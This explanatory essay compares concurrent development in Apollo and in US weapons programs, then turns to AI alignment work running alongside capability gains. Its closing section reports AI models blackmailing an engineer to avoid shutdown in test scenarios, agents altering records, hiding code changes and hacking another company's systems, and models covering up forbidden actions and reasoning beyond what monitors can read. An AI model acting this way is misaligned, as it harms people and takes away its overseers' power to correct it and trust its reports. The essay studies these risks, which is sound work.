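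The first Apollo crew flew on 11 October 1968, nearly 20 months later than planned and 23 months after the last Gemini flight. In May 1967 NASA raised its estimate for the whole program by $472 million, or about 2 percent, mostly because of the longer schedule. During the delay, NASA launched the Saturn V twice and tested a lunar module in orbit, all without crews. The rocket's engineers did not need the new cabin, so the fire delayed the program as a whole much less than it delayed crewed flights.

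### The first two Saturn Vs

The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967 as Apollo 4, ten months after the date in Mueller's memo, mainly because of problems with the second stage. In the summer of 1967 inspectors in California found about 80 flaws in the welds of the sixth copy of that stage. They then found similar flaws in the first copy, which was already part of the rocket in Florida, so workers had to take the rocket apart. A countdown rehearsal that should have lasted one week took three. When the rocket flew, all three stages worked on the first try, and von Braun admitted to Rudolph that he had never thought it possible.

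Apollo 6, the second flight, went badly on 4 April 1968. Near the end of the first stage's burn, the rocket began to vibrate lengthwise about five times a second, which engineers call "pogo". Part of the adapter that would house the lunar module fell away. Two of the second stage's five engines shut down early, and the third stage would not restart in orbit. Mueller later said that the flight "will have to be defined as a failure", according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*.

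Pogo occurred when the pulsing of the first-stage engines nearly matched the whole rocket's own frequency, and each made the other worse. The engines pulsed naturally at about 5.5 cycles per second, while the rocket's frequency changed as it burned propellant and reached 5.25 after about 125 seconds. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* explains that Apollo 4 had vibrated less, probably because its stand-in for the lunar module did not have the weight and shape of a real one. Apollo 6 carried a realistic stand-in, and technicians had also tuned two engines to the same frequency by mistake.

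Stage-by-stage testing would probably not have caught the pogo oscillation on Apollo 6, since a shorter rocket with ballast on top vibrates at different frequencies. Apollo 6 therefore supports Mueller's main technical argument, even though the flight failed.

The engine failures on Apollo 6 came from a thin pipe that carried liquid hydrogen to the igniter and had flexible sections, called bellows, to absorb movement. In ground tests the cold pipe liquefied the air around it, and the trapped liquid damped the vibration. In space there was no air to liquefy. When engineers ran hydrogen through eight of the pipes in a vacuum chamber, all eight broke within 100 seconds. During the flight, one pipe broke in the second stage and shut down its engine, and a misdirected electrical signal then closed a valve on a healthy engine. The pipe on the third stage broke too. Six of these engines had worked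 on Apollo 4, so flying more rockets might have taken a while to reveal the fault, which a cheap test under realistic conditions revealed almost at once.

Engineers replaced the pipe's bellows with simple bends. More than a thousand people worked on a cure for pogo, and several early attempts made the vibration worse. The final fix put helium gas into the valves on the oxygen lines, where it acted as a shock absorber.

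### Putting a crew on the third rocket

Robert Gilruth, who ran the spacecraft center in Houston, had wanted three uncrewed flights even before Apollo 6 failed. Mueller himself had asked for two successes in his memo, and NASA had one. But on 24 April, less than three weeks after the failure, Phillips recommended preparing the third Saturn V for a crew, with the option of flying it without one. Preparations could continue while engineers tested the repairs, and managers could wait until the autumn to decide.

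The new pipes had passed firing tests in August, and in October they worked in flight on the smaller Saturn IB that launched the first Apollo crew. The pogo fix had also passed ground firings, but its first flight would carry three people.

The plan for that flight also changed because the lunar module was late. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives Phillips's estimate that the module would not be ready until March 1969. George Low, the spacecraft manager in Houston, proposed flying without it and sending the crew around the Moon. Mueller reviewed every Apollo 6 problem in September before recommending that the flight carry a crew, and NASA did not approve the lunar flight until November.

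Individuals could still delay the work. At a two-day meeting, the contractors were close to declaring the rocket ready when von Braun noticed that Dieter Grau, his head of quality, looked doubtful. When von Braun asked what he wanted, Grau requested one more complete check, which took extra weeks and turned up numerous small mistakes. The last ground test of the pogo fix ended on 18 December, three days before launch. Apollo 8 then flew to the Moon and back with no trouble from the rocket.

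Von Braun said a crew aboard Apollo 6 would have come home safely, but NASA has since written that the vibration might have injured them. Flying people on the next rocket was defensible because engineers had reproduced the pipe failure and understood the vibration. One success in two flights would not have justified it alone.

### How concurrent Apollo was

Production overlapped with testing. Mueller's schedule called for three Saturn Vs to reach Florida by the month of the first launch, and North American was already working on the sixth second stage before the first had flown. Because of this overlap, the factory repeated a weld fault in several stages, but having several stages to inspect also helped the company find the fault before launch.

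Apollo overlapped testing with use much less than the Air Force's missile programs did. The Air Force had to hand its missiles to new crews at a dozen bases and keep them ready for years. NASA launched 13 Saturn Vs, all from one site with the designers on call, and could postpone any launch. A fault found late in Apollo usually meant a delay, but on Atlas it could mean that a missile on alert would not work.

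Money also made the overlap safer. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* puts Apollo's funding at more than $2.5 billion in 1965 and over $3 billion a year soon afterward. NASA could afford to pull a first stage out of the factory for pogo tests or assign a thousand people to one vibration problem. Yet the budget was still too small to complete the older, more cautious plan by 1969, and Mueller chose all-up testing partly because he could not afford that plan's flights.

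The senators disagreed about how firm the landing deadline should be. The committee considered it essential to managing the program and warned that without a schedule Apollo would take ever more time and money. Brooke and Percy thought it should be "more incentive than directive" and said that the country would accept a landing in the 1970s. NASA delayed the crewed flights after the fire and still landed about five months before the deadline. Nobody can say whether its managers would have been as patient with another long delay in 1969.

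## Does concurrency save time, and at what cost?

Atlas, Polaris and Apollo all moved quickly, but their success does not show how much of the speed came from overlap. There was no second Atlas program, for example, that waited for flight tests and could serve as a comparison. Military aircraft allow a better comparison because the United States developed dozens of them after 1945, some with heavy overlap and some with prototypes first. Researchers have been comparing the results since the 1950s.

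### The gamble as a formula

Poole (2013), in *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968*, describes concurrency as a gamble. If the first tests reveal nothing serious, the program saves a lot of time. If they force significant changes, which he says happened often, it loses time and money. In terms of time, the gamble pays on average when

*S* > *p* × *R*

Here *S* is the number of months that overlap saves if nothing goes wrong, *p* is the probability of a major redesign, and *R* is the number of months that overlap adds to the redesign delay. A program that tests first also has to redesign a bad wing, but it doesn't have to replace a factory's tools or modify finished aircraft.

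The numbers in these two examples are invented.

| | Familiar technology | New technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months saved if there is no redesign (*S*) | 24 | 12 |
| Chance of a major redesign (*p*) | 30% | 70% |
| Extra months a redesign costs (*R*) | 20 | 30 |
| Expected loss (*p* × *R*) | 6 months | 21 months |
| Average result | 18 months gained | 9 months lost |

With the familiar technology, overlap is faster even if the redesign happens, because 20 months is less than 24. With the new technology, overlap saves time on average only if the chance of a redesign is below 40 percent (12/30). A government that badly wants a weapon early might still choose overlap for a 30 percent chance of gaining a year, accepting a 70 percent chance of finishing 18 months later than a cautious program would.

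Suppose a redesign also wastes $200 million in tools and rework. In the first example the expected waste is $60 million, and if the program costs $3 million a month to keep running, finishing 18 months sooner saves $54 million, so overlap can add almost nothing to the total cost. The Air Force went further and argued that, barring a complete failure, its missile programs cost much less with concurrency than they would have under "fly before buy", because indirect costs ran as high as direct ones. That argument holds only if *p* is low, and RAND's economists thought *p* was usually high.

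### What RAND found in aircraft programs

*Military Research and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958) examined the histories of many postwar fighters and bombers, most postwar engines and every postwar bombing and navigation system. The services were then trying to make concurrency safer by fitting subsystems together early, preparing factories while prototypes were still being tested, and ordering large numbers of test vehicles. According to Poole, RAND's analysts concluded in 1958 that these measures often created more problems than they solved. To fit the parts together early, planners had to set the weight and dimensions of electronic equipment almost to the last pound and fraction of an inch before they had test results. When the results differed from the plan, the surrounding parts had to change too.

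Burton Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) later gave the clearest evidence, drawing on about fifty case studies, including six fighters. Four of the six ended up with different engines than their designers had planned, three had different electronics, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one kept its original technology and role. Perry (1972), in *A Prototype Strategy for Aircraft Development*, identifies it as the F-106, which arrived five years late.

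Of 24 weapon systems that Klein checked, only three finished with the engine first chosen for them. He also looked at about a dozen airborne radars built on principles that engineers understood by 1945. For all but two, developers spent several times as much money after the first full test as before it. If five airframes in six need major changes, *p* is about 83 percent, and overlap is worthwhile only when it saves almost as many months as a redesign adds. Six fighters are too few for a precise estimate, but the engines and radars also suggest that major changes are common.

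Klein thought these surprises were a normal part of development. A bridge builder mostly applies what engineers already know, while the developer of a fighter is still learning what is possible and what it will cost. Whether to wait depends on how the manager can improve the estimates. If the only way is to spend the whole $100 million budget, the manager may as well commit at the start. If a small early test can remove much of the uncertainty, committing before the test gives up the chance to make a better choice. Klein thought development was usually closer to the second case.

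### The F-102's tools

The F-102 interceptor was the kind of program RAND had in mind. The US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that it was the first aircraft the Air Force managed as a complete "weapon system", and that the Air Force tried to save time by letting Convair begin low-rate production before development testing started. Convair received authority to build 42 test aircraft and to tool up for 125 aircraft a month.

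Drag on the delta wing then kept the aircraft below the speed of sound. The first ten aircraft were so far along that Convair had to finish them in the old shape. The redesign forced Convair to throw away 20,000 of its 30,000 tools, and the next version was too heavy. According to Poole, another retooling wasted $30 million in tools, and Convair spent even more on airframes that it had to rework or scrap. Foote reports that the Air Force also took delivery of 459 F-102As, nearly half of those built, without adequate fire control systems and later had to modify them.

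The F-102 needed two major redesigns. For a program like that, *p* in the formula should be the expected number of redesigns, which can be greater than one. Even with the same bad wing, Convair would have had much less to throw away if it had tooled up for only a few aircraft a month. In the mid-1950s the Air Force adopted a policy of holding production at a low rate for 18 to 24 months while testing finished, which gives up some of *S* to reduce *R*.

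RAND tested concurrency more directly in a study for the Air Force published in February 1963. It analyzed twelve aircraft programs, and a review of ten fighters and seven bombers compared how long each took to deliver its first squadron. The concurrent programs took as long as any that built prototypes first. Poole says the analysts recommended building prototypes quickly and cheaply, especially when an aircraft needed a major technical advance.

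This was the right comparison because it measured elapsed time rather than lateness against a plan. But Perry acknowledges that the main objection to RAND's work on prototypes was that its examples came from an earlier period and were too unlike newer programs. If the concurrent aircraft were also more ambitious, overlap may have saved time even though they took as long as the others. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so the result is evidence against large time savings but does not rule out modest ones.

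### The Air Force's reply

In August 1963, Senator John McClellan asked Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, why the service had not flown competing F-111 fighter-bombers against each other. Zuckert called RAND's report "interesting" but not "conclusive by any means", arguing that nobody learns about a weapon system until they have used it. A Pentagon memorandum of December 1966 made the same case with figures. The Pentagon had spent about $2 billion on the Terrier, Talos and Tartar ship-to-air missiles, then had to spend another $350 million correcting faults in missiles already installed.

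RAND and the Air Force disagreed partly about where unexpected problems arise. Klein thought that production problems usually took comparatively little effort to solve, and that the serious ones came up in development, where a prototype would expose them. The Pentagon thought many faults appeared only in mass production or in the field, where prototypes would not reveal them. Experience with the missiles, including Atlas, supports the Pentagon's view. But if faults appear only in the field, a factory running at full speed builds them into more weapons before anyone notices. The evidence therefore weakens the case for prototypes without strengthening the case for early mass production. It is a better argument for putting a small number of production models into service and waiting for faults to appear.

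Perry found only one close comparison between the two methods from 1945 to 1965. In March 1964 Convair decided to build a prototype of a light attack aircraft, the Charger, with its own money and mostly on wooden jigs. It flew that November. The Navy instead chose North American's design, the OV-10A, and ordered seven, which the company built on tools that could produce four a month.

| | Charger | OV-10A |
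| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from go-ahead to first flight | About 8 months | About 9 months |
| Aircraft | 1 | 7 |
| Flying hours | 193 in 11 months | About 650 in two years |
| Approximate cost | $3.3 million | $38 million |

The Charger's flights revealed too much drag, poor stability at low speed and dangerous noise in the front seat. Convair had a list of design changes ready when a pilot's error destroyed the aircraft. The OV-10A also needed substantial redesign after its flight tests. Convair had left out expensive items such as the ejection seat, and Perry warns that seven aircraft may have yielded much more information than one. Still, Convair spent less than a tenth as much and found serious faults before it had a factory to change.

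### Sixty years of changing policy

The Pentagon kept using overlap in the 1960s, although Harold Brown, its head of research, told Congress in 1962 that it was justifiable "only in a very few vital programs". While Robert McNamara was Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon tried total package procurement, in which one company bid for a weapon's development, production and support before designing it. For the C-5A transport, officials also cut 21 months from the schedule. Foote describes a hasty design, followed by cost overruns that brought Lockheed close to bankruptcy. He blames inflation and poor management as well as overlap.

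Electronics programs had similar trouble. The Air Force planned to start flight-testing the F-111's Mark II avionics only six months before production deliveries, too late for the results to improve the first sets. The cost estimate rose from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968. Poole cites an internal reviewer who called rushed contract work and forced overlap the biggest mistakes but did not think they fully explained the overrun. The reviewer also blamed the contractor for bidding low and expecting to make up the difference through later contract changes.

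An early commitment can also waste money if the government stops wanting the weapon. Glennan estimates in *Policies for Military Research and Development* that the B-70 bomber program spent about $1.5 billion on technology. Much of that work was useful elsewhere, but a substantial part went to fitting subsystems together, planning for training and supply, and laying out production for an aircraft the Air Force never bought in quantity. After that experience, the Pentagon required programs to have the needed technology "sufficiently in hand" before major development began, though officials could waive the rule.

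The policy then reversed more than once. David Packard, who became Deputy Secretary of Defense in 1969, found almost every program he reviewed in trouble because production had started before engineers finished development, so he revived "fly before buy". In July 1970, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which the Nixon administration had asked to review the Pentagon, recommended "a general rule against concurrent development and production efforts".

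The services resisted, sometimes for good reasons. In April 1970 the Navy told Congress that a twelve-month production break and delay in the F-14 fighter program would cost $896 million. The Navy was an interested party, but delay does cost money when a contractor has to lay off trained workers and rehire them. By March 1971 Packard was accepting limited production before testing ended, provided the rate stayed very low.

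In 1977 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, studied why weapons were taking so long. It reviewed about sixty programs and found no clear correlation between concurrency and poor results. Some of the most concurrent programs, including Polaris, Minuteman and the Boeing 727 airliner, were also among the most successful. The board called concurrency "highly desirable" once the government clearly intended to deploy a weapon, and said the amount should depend on technical risk and urgency. The Pentagon dropped its rule against unnecessary concurrency.

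Next came DIVAD, an Army antiaircraft gun that combined an existing tank chassis, an existing gun and a fighter's radar. William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, called it one of the most concurrent programs under way in 1980. The parts were proven and two contractors had competed for the job, so *p* looked low. The combination did not work well enough, particularly at long range against newer Soviet helicopters, and the Pentagon canceled it in August 1985 after buying 146 guns. The economist Jacques Gansler drew a different lesson, that there is little value in quickly building the wrong system.

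A second commission, which Packard chaired, recommended in 1986 that programs finish testing prototypes before production. Congress partly adopted this recommendation in its defense authorization act for fiscal year 1987, which barred major programs from going beyond low-rate production until they finished initial operational tests, which use production models in realistic field conditions.

### What the statistics can show

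*Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, tried to measure the effect of concurrency by comparing fourteen major weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s. Glass defined overlap as the share of planned initial operational testing time that remained when officials approved production. If a program planned 20 months of tests and officials approved production after eight, its overlap was 60 percent. The cost figures exclude the effects of inflation and of changes in the number ordered.

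| Overlap | Programs | Unit cost as a share of the original estimate | Delay as a share of the planned schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 288% | 49% |
| Medium (33–66%) | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low (under 33%) | 5 | 193% | 59% |

Cost growth tended to rise with overlap, but the correlation was only 0.38, so overlap accounted for about 14 percent of the variation. The CH-47 helicopter had high overlap and little cost growth, while the Stinger missile had low overlap and tripled in cost. With only fourteen programs, a correlation that large would appear by chance nearly one time in five even if overlap had no effect.

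The effect could still be large. In the line that best fits the CBO's figures, unit cost grows by about 15 percent of the original estimate for every ten points of overlap, which would be a serious expense if the effect were real. The sample is too small to distinguish such an effect from none. Part of the relationship may also arise because urgent and difficult weapons are likely to have both more overlap and more trouble.

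The correlation between overlap and delay had a magnitude of only 0.12, and in the CBO's figures the more concurrent programs slipped slightly less. But the study measured delay against each program's own plan, so it cannot show whether overlap saves time. For example, a concurrent program planned for five years that slips by 49 percent would take about seven and a half years, while a sequential program planned for seven years that slips by 59 percent would take about eleven. Glass noted that the Pentagon never submitted a non-concurrent plan for comparison, and he suggested that Congress ask for one on high-priority programs.

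The CBO also did not measure how well the weapons worked. In the late 1960s Richard Stubbing, a federal budget official, reviewed the electronics of thirteen aircraft and missile programs and found that only four achieved more than 75 percent of the reliability their specifications required. Development, which took five to seven years in the 1950s, had shrunk to three or four. Two successes were developed differently. The Sidewinder missile had a nine-year development in which contractors tried several approaches to the hardest parts, and the F-4 fighter won a competition between prototypes.

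Later research on prototypes has not produced a simple rule either. *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development*, a RAND study (Drezner, 1992), concluded that programs differ too much for any general test of when to build a prototype. The Niskanen Center, a Washington policy institute, calls the statistical record mixed but notes that RAND found benefits for large programs with less mature technology. For those programs, the formula also favors waiting, because *p* is high.

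### The F-35 and Sentinel

The F-35 fighter is the largest recent case of concurrency. The Pentagon approved the first production lot in 2007, but the aircraft did not finish initial operational tests until 2023. By then Lockheed Martin had built well over 900. In 2012 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's senior weapons buyer, called the early production "acquisition malpractice". A year later, Congress's auditors reported that reworking aircraft to fix faults found in testing was projected to cost $1.7 billion.

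That is less than half a percent of a purchase of roughly $400 billion, so retrofits alone do not explain the program's expense. The figure leaves out the time that aircraft spent in modification instead of flying, and it does not show whether the fighter arrived sooner than it would have with less overlap. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power research group, counts the F-35 among the aircraft that the services bought later than intended. Early production committed money and allies to the program, which made it hard to cancel, and this may have been worth more to its supporters than any time saved.

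In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated that Sentinel, the ICBM that is to replace Minuteman III, would cost about $141 billion, 81 percent more than the 2020 estimate. It kept the program but withdrew its approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. Officials attributed most of the increase to the silos, launch centers and cables. The Air Force had expected to reuse the Minuteman silos, but in 2025 it said that it would mostly have to dig new ones. Atlas had shown that it is expensive to start building bases before the design is settled. Sentinel's planners had not tested their assumption about the sixty-year-old bases, which a test conversion before the 2020 decision could have checked.

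Policy has since moved toward speed again. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a review of major programs more than 15 percent late or over cost, for possible cancellation. That November Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul that put fast delivery first and sought at least two qualified suppliers for critical parts through initial production. A second supplier is closer to parallel development than to overlap, and it protects a program even when *p* is high. But pressure to deliver quickly can push managers to order production before tests are finished. Acquisition Talk suggests that overlap works when a program gives up detailed long-range plans and builds, tests and revises in small batches. This fits the evidence from the F-102, since small batches keep *R* low, but is harder to apply to silos.

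### Why the missiles cannot settle the question

Supporters of concurrency usually cite Polaris, Minuteman and Atlas. These few programs were not fully independent of one another, and people remember them because they succeeded. The Air Force chose the B-70, the Skybolt missile and the Dyna-Soar spaceplane for similar treatment, and none of them entered service. Foote attributes this to their lacking the independence and political backing that the ballistic missile program had. The government also came to doubt that it needed some of them, so their failure is not clear evidence against concurrency either.

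The successful programs also had the highest national priority, generous budgets and some of the country's best engineers. Any of these could have sped up a sequential program. Comparing Atlas with the delayed cruise missiles Snark and Navaho can't isolate the effect of concurrency, because they differed in too many other ways.

The Army's Davy Crockett shows that high priority and a powerful manager do not remove the risks of overlapping development and production. It was a small nuclear weapon that a crew could carry and fire near the front line. The Army gave it top priority among its ordnance projects in 1958, put one colonel in charge with unusual powers, and sent drawings to production engineers as soon as designers finished them. The weapon met its March 1962 deadline, but according to Poole, it was so dangerous and unreliable that it stayed in service only a few years.

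Overlap also looks cheaper for missiles than for aircraft, because even missile test flights require a production line. Much of the kind of tooling that Convair risked on the F-102 would have been a necessary expense on Atlas. The main risk on Atlas was in the early bases and the missiles meant for deployment, so the formula should include only the months they saved and the rework they caused.

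## How AI alignment is being developed alongside capabilities

AI companies start training the next model before they have finished with the last one, and they release models whose alignment they cannot yet guarantee. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets it tasks and rewards good results, which teaches it to write code, solve problems and work as an assistant. Alignment training uses written examples and RL to teach the model how to behave. In theory, testing, release and monitoring follow.

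In practice these stages overlap, much as they did on Atlas. In 2025, the Claude 4 models were the first that Anthropic assessed for alignment while still training them, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers monitoring during both training and use, and a review before the company's staff begin using a model. One of the two models at the center of the report's assessment, Model 2, was available only inside the company.

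New models also arrive quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, lists four record-setting models from September 2024 to April 2025. Since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the record on that index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in late 2025 to GPT-6.2 by November 2026, with at least four versions in between, or roughly one new model every ten weeks.

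At that pace, a year-long research project ends up describing a model several versions old. Kutasov and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, but they ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both released in 2025.

### Why developers want frontier models for safety research

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety researchers need to work on the most capable ("frontier") models, because some problems appear only in capable systems and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Its August 2026 risk report has a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier company, according to the table of contents in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary.

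There is some evidence that some alignment problems are hard to find without newer models. Nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats. That had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once models began to act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Researchers who had only older chatbots would have found it hard to discover this.

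The argument that alignment research needs frontier models applies to less of that research than companies sometimes suggest. Kutasov and colleagues found useful training methods using models that were no longer the company's best, so finding a problem may require a frontier model more often than working on a solution does. Companies also earn money from frontier models, so they would have a reason to build them even if the research argument were weak.

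### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, then run it on a large scale to help align stronger systems.

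The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, imitated a future in which people have to supervise models smarter than themselves. The researchers had a model about as able as GPT-2 label the answers to a set of tasks, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, errors included. Using a method that let GPT-4 keep answers it was confident about, they got it to perform close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than the weaker model but worse than GPT-4 trained on correct labels. This method worked much less well for the models that developers use to score chatbot answers.

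Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four-year project, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never supplied the promised fifth. Leike moved to Anthropic and contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*.

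The four-year plan was due to finish in July 2027 but ended too early to show whether its technical goal was realistic. It did show how easily a company can fail to protect alignment work that competes with its products for computing power.

Narrower goals have gone better. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an in-house method of bypassing the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company marked the goal complete on 6 October. People can check a goal like that by comparing the weaknesses found in-house with those found by outsiders, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a model is aligned.

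### What alignment training has achieved

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models from many developers in invented dilemmas, or "honeypots", where an unethical act would help the model reach its goal. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior or had just failed to cover it, and concluded that it was mostly the second. They argue that when alignment training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it absorbed in pretraining, which includes a lot of fiction about dangerous machines. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

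Researchers trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaging over honeypot tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Amount | Misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in scenarios like the test | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values and ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
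| A larger set of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

The second row is surprising because the examples closely resembled the test and the model behaved correctly in every one. Showing the right action helped much less than showing the reasons for it. The advice set was far from the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, with no tools or actions to take, yet it worked as well as a set 28 times larger. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Leaving out that step removed most of the benefit.

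In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises also reduced misbehavior, even when the model had no use for the tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that models that were better aligned at the start of RL remained better aligned than the others. However, the researchers ran only RL exercises aimed at preventing harm, so the test is weaker evidence about RL that trains coding or research skills.

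Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but these scores are weaker evidence of alignment than they seem. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did. Later models may also have been trained on text about the test, which was public by the time developers gathered their pretraining data. Better evidence is that the model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment that it had not trained for.

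Researchers reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that agents in later simulated deployments still altered records and hid a code change. The company concedes that its audits can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model, so that developers don't have to judge it only by what it writes. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed at a full account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

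Developers now catch a lot of misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but gains in capability are making this method less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Real incidents have added to the pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Lindsey writes that Claude models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that finding out why often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

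The most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Even six months, the short end of the team's planning range, is enough time for two or three new models at the recent pace of releases.

Lindsey is also more pessimistic about alignment training than Kutasov and colleagues were seven months earlier. He writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to new situations and never claimed that all of it does. But neither gives developers a reliable way to predict which training will carry over.

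### METR's reviews

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues step by step that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. It usually agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but often thought the evidence was weak.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

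In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the new rating on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out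 of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. With more access, the reviewers might have found stronger safeguards or more problems.

When people agree that a model is safe, their reason matters more than the agreement. Safeguards that make one model safe may also work for the next, provided they keep up with its capabilities. But if a model is safe because it is weak, each gain in capability makes it less safe, and the developer has to make the case for safety again with every model.

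By November METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research, though its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic's best tests of how well its models could do AI research were no longer hard enough to measure further gains. For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers much more access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of that evidence and have to rely on METR's judgment.

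### Tying the pace of capabilities to safety

Several developers already have rules that link alignment and capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which a company names in advance the capabilities that would be too dangerous without enough safeguards, such as helping people with only basic training make biological weapons. The company then tests for these capabilities before deciding on development or release. Each company writes its own framework, and the rules work only as long as the tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a safer one.

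In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that doesn't wear out in this way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

- Loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*
- Perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss

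Suppose the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4 (lower is better for both), so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. He acknowledged weaknesses, including that perplexity does not capture progress made after pretraining.

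That weakness is large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to RL.

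Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap would slow progress. He used models with published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can measure their perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as the overall record for open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. A cap could therefore at most halve the speed of progress. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, their gains would fall from 14 points a year to about 7, slightly above the 6 a year for models without reasoning. Ivanov doubts that the ratio would hold exactly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

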